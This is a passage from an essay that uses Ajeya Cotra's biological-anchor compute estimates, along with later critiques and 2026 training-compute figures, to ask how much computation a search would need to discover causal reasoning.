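Working out that the man forced into shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.5 took three arithmetic operations. Causal reasoning can take little computation once the procedure is known, so any large amount of computation must go into finding the procedure. If companies could afford a search over designs that finds it, nobody would need to understand causality first. If the search would need more computation than the world's computers could ever supply, Pearl's advice to build the structure in would be right in practice, even if a search could succeed in principle.

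The best-known compute estimates come from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She announced them in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. That is a much broader goal than causal reasoning, but a system that could do most office work would have to reason about causes, so a search that found such a system would also have found causal reasoning.

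Earlier forecasters, such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, mostly asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra's report tried to estimate the cost of finding the right program to run on such a computer. In an interview for Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, she said the earlier forecasters had underestimated that cost.

### One lifetime and a billion years

Cotra took her figure for the brain from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. An adult brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate was that a computer would need one to ten operations to reproduce each signal's effect. That gives roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Many people suspect that the brain also does a lot of computation elsewhere, for example inside neurons. There are about a thousand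 times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse for neurons to dominate the total. Cotra thought the figure could be off by a couple of powers of ten.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who grows up and reaches the age of 30 has used

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra called this the lifetime anchor. It estimates the compute needed for learning, assuming someone has already written down the baby's learning algorithm. In terms of Pearl's exchange with Bengio, it includes the compute needed to fill in the blanks of the inborn template, but not the compute needed to produce the template.

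The evolution anchor adds the cost of finding the template, by summing the computation in all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor over that period was much like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second. She put the length of the search at about 10^16 seconds, so the total is

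10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate is heavily rounded. Cotra's report refers to both 600 million years and a billion years, but the choice changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The number of worms matters more. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the worms, but people did not exist for almost all of the period.

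Adding up the compute used by all these animals' brains is meant to estimate the compute needed for a search, in which every animal is a trial of a slightly different design and failed trials use as much compute as successful ones. One later critic called the sum absurd because each animal learns separately from the others. It would be absurd as an estimate of the compute needed for learning.

A better complaint is that evolution wasted much of this computation. The number of worms depended on how much food there was, not on how many trials the search needed. Survival is also a noisy test, since a well-designed worm may be eaten anyway. Cotra's report makes both points and suggests that engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests. Gradient descent saves even more computation where it applies. Measuring separately how each of 100 billion weights affects a network's error would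 take about 100 billion runs of the network. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the weights with about as much computation as three runs.

### Searching for the baby's learning algorithm

The genome anchor falls between these two estimates and comes closest to the kind of search in dispute. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, far too few to list the strength of every synapse, so most of what it contributes to the mind must be instructions for growing a brain that learns.

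Cotra imagined a model with one parameter for each byte of the genome, running at about 10^16 FLOP per second, her estimate for a transformative model. Training would set the parameters, and the resulting model would then learn about the world for itself. As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, each data point in this training lasts several years, because the only way to judge a learning algorithm is to let it learn. Apart from the length of its data points, the search would be as efficient as ordinary machine learning.

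Cotra's median estimate for this anchor was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. A three-year trial at 10^16 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate allows three billion trials, or four for each number in the design. The compute attributed to evolution would allow 10^17 trials of the same length. The difference is roughly what Cotra expected engineers to gain by searching more cleverly than natural selection.

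She still gave the genome anchor little weight. "We don't make models like that", she told Filan. She said two-stage learning of this type was unpopular and did not seem to have worked very well where researchers had tried it, as in neural architecture search. Filan mentioned a favourite example, HyperNEAT, which uses evolution to find a small network that calculates every weight of a larger one, but admitted that it did not seem to work well either. The objection was reasonable in 2020, but it is weaker now that Oh's team has found a reinforcement learning rule by machine that beats the hand-written ones.

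Cotra also gave less weight to the lifetime anchor. Trained models had always needed more training on a task than people did, and she thought somebody would already have trained a transformative model if it cost only a million dollars. She set the anchor's median at 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^24 because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones.

She put most of her confidence in three other estimates, which extrapolated from existing networks to one about the size of a brain. They differ in how long the network acts before it gets feedback. The median estimate is about 10^31 FLOP if feedback comes after every word, as in text prediction, and about 10^38 if it takes as long as an animal waits to find out whether it will reproduce. Causal learning includes both extremes. An agent that pulls a lever sees at once whether the door opens, while a doctor may wait ten years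 to learn whether a treatment prevented a disease.

According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra gave these three estimates a combined weight of 65%. The evolution anchor got 10%, and so did the possibility that every estimate was far too low. That leaves 15% for the lifetime and genome anchors together.

### The chance that no budget is enough

Pearl's supporters would want to raise that last 10% to more than half. Jennifer Lin argued in a 2022 review of Cotra's report that it should be much larger. Her main worry was that the brain might depend on some special design outside the range of current architectures. Evolution's example would then be of little use unless somebody could specify a set of architectures broad enough to contain the design and small enough for a computer to search efficiently.

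Even the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution would not be enough to try every program in a search space that is drawn too widely. *AutoML-Zero* uses 65 operations. Suppose that a program is simply a list of these operations, ignoring which values each one works on, and that testing a program takes only 10^9 FLOP, a tiny fraction of a second on a modern chip. Then 10^41 FLOP would allow 10^32 tests, but there are 65^18, or about 4 × 10^32, programs with 18 instructions. An estimate such as 10^41 FLOP is therefore informative only for a search that partial successes can guide.

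A commenter replied that the possibility Lin described was real but very unlikely. The commenter put Lin's odds at about 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and said even 5% would be generous given the history of AI and what is known about the brain. Lin accepted this description. She added that if the odds are a matter of intuition, they may settle the question before anyone estimates the compute, because people who believe strongly in a special design will not change their minds because of the estimate.

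Evidence since 2022 favours the commenter on causal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has no published component for causation, yet it does well on CLadder, even allowing for the shortcuts in that test. Lin's point about search spaces still holds, since nobody found the transformer by searching a space designed without knowing what would work.

### The cost of somewhere to live

Cotra's estimate for evolution includes only the computation done by nervous systems. But neurons respond to food, predators, weather and other animals, so rerunning evolution on a computer would mean simulating those too. Critics of the estimate pointed out that even AlphaGo, the Go program, needed a simulated board as well as a network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no compute, and simulating the video game Minecraft takes at most about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, but nobody knows how much more detail a world must have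 before intelligence can evolve in it.

A defender of the estimate tried to work out whether including the environment would raise it much. If the brains require 10^25 FLOP per second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP per second per square metre. A plot ten metres by ten would get 10^12, about the power of a good graphics card, which can run a detailed physical simulation.

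The estimate rises if the computer has to simulate what each animal encounters, not just each plot of land. Giving each of the 10^21 worms a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP per second, would take 10^32 FLOP per second and raise the total for all of evolution from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. The defender thought the worms did not matter that much and would have given graphics cards only to the larger animals. Others raised difficulties that the estimate leaves out, such as animals that move between plots, or the problem-solving that bodies do without neurons, as in the immune system.

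The objection is less serious for causal reasoning than for intelligence in general. Dasgupta's five-variable worlds, for example, take much less compute to simulate than the agents take to run. Language-model agents can also act on real computers, which respond to interventions without needing to be simulated. But a world that is too simple may reward habits as much as causal reasoning, in which case saving compute on the environment has no benefit.

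Running time is a separate constraint from total compute. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10^20 FLOP per second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years, to perform 10^30 operations. Cotra replied that developers can use many more machines at once by doing much of the work in parallel, for instance by processing 100 million examples as 1,000 steps of 100,000 examples each. She was less sure this would work for the evolution anchor, where one generation has to live before the next can begin.

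### Only successes leave observers

Even a perfect estimate of the computation evolution used on Earth might understate how much is needed to repeat the result, because Earth may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose that intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million. The inhabitants of that planet will still see that evolution produced intelligence there, but a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate a million planets on average. At 10^41 FLOP per planet, that would take 10^47 FLOP.

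Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose one hypothesis is that half of all suitable planets produce intelligent observers, and another is that one in a million does. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. A large enough universe would contain observers under either hypothesis, all from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither. According to the self-indication assumption, people should give more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies. The first hypothesis implies 500,000 times as many, so under this assumption our existence is very strong evidence for it.

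Some evidence does not depend on the choice. Abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, such as crows and octopuses, are a fairer sample of what evolution tends to produce than human intelligence is, because we could have found ourselves here without them. The last common ancestor of rooks and humans lived more than 300 million years ago, so if Guillem the rook did understand something about traps, part of that ability probably evolved twice.

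However, both lineages started with neurons, so this evidence cannot show how lucky it was that nervous systems appeared at all. It also doesn't cover the invention of controlled trials. Both gaps matter less for an AI search than for a full repeat of evolution, because engineers already have networks that learn and can train them on text about controlled trials.

### What training costs in 2026

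Developers have trained models using more compute than a human lifetime but far less than any of the searches. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. The remaining models may have taken more, and a reply to the same post uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them.

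The highest public compute estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which takes its figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra also did best on the questions with definite answers in *CausalDS*. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

| Cotra's estimate | FLOP | Compared with a run of 10^26 | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
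|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, simple sum | 10^24 | 100 times smaller | 940 times smaller |
| Lifetime, adjusted median | 10^28 | 100 times larger | 11 times larger |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 30 million times larger | 3 million times larger |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^15 times larger | 10^14 times larger |

Except for the simple sum, Cotra's figures estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods, and methods have since improved. Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If it falls to a third each year, then after six years a given amount of compute can do what once took 3^6 = 729 times as much. A run of 10^26 in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 methods, and GPT-6 Astra's run to about 7 × 10^29. Both exceed the adjusted lifetime estimate. Astra's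 run would still have to be 15 times larger to reach the lowest estimate based on existing networks, and more than 10^11 times larger to reach the evolution estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecasts were close on spending and on the price of computation, but that she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over six years, 30% annual growth multiplies the value of a FLOP by about 5, while 200% multiplies it by 729. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her estimates for the lifetime and for evolution depend on the figures for synapses and worms, not on the date.

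Hardware alone will not close the remaining gap. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest run would reach the genome anchor in about 10 years and the evolution anchor in about 22. But a current AI chip performs very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so the evolution anchor's 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules. Humanity uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year in total, so the search would take more than 100 million years' worth of energy at that rate.

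### Where the rest of the search took place

A training run is only the last stage of a search that people had been carrying out for a long time. The table therefore doesn't show that evolution was extremely wasteful, or that finding causal reasoning takes about 10^26 operations.

Part of that search was for the architecture. As Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines it, a model's training computation covers only the training of that one model. It leaves out every earlier model, and every experiment with a design that did not work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how software improves: researchers think of ideas, and a separate supply of computing power tests them. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

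(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times the compute with the same researchers would make progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Progress would be zero without any research labour, whether from people or AI. The formula fits Tadepalli's remark that without researchers there is nothing worth running, though nobody designed it to describe a blind search.

Small-scale tests cannot always replace researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Dividing a network into experts, as DeepSeek does, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. An automated search could test a thousand designs at the smaller size using 10^23 FLOP, but it might easily miss a 10% improvement. Testing them all at the larger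 size would take 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as training a typical 2026 Claude model.

People did the other part of the search, and their findings are in the training data. In 1954, more than a million American children took part in the trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. A sentence reporting that the vaccine worked is about 20 words long. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word, so a network with 100 billion weights can train on the sentence using about 10^13 FLOP, as much as a brain performs in a hundredth of a second. To discover the same fact for itself, a system would need to run a trial on children or simulate them very accurately.

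Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. If each used about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, together they have performed about 10^35 FLOP, a billion times as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Most of that thinking had nothing to do with causes and left no written trace, so the figure is only an upper bound on the computation contributed by the people who wrote the training text. It also excludes the computation involved in evolving brains that could run a trial.

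None of this makes much difference to a company or a forecaster, because the transformer and the library already exist and nobody has to develop them again. A learned system that reasons about causes after 10^26 FLOP of training is just as useful no matter who did the earlier work.

To estimate how much compute a search would need to find causal reasoning without help from anyone who understood it, researchers would have to start with simple parts and an environment to act in, without a transformer or text. *AutoML-Zero* used neither, but its best program only learned to tell pairs of image categories apart.
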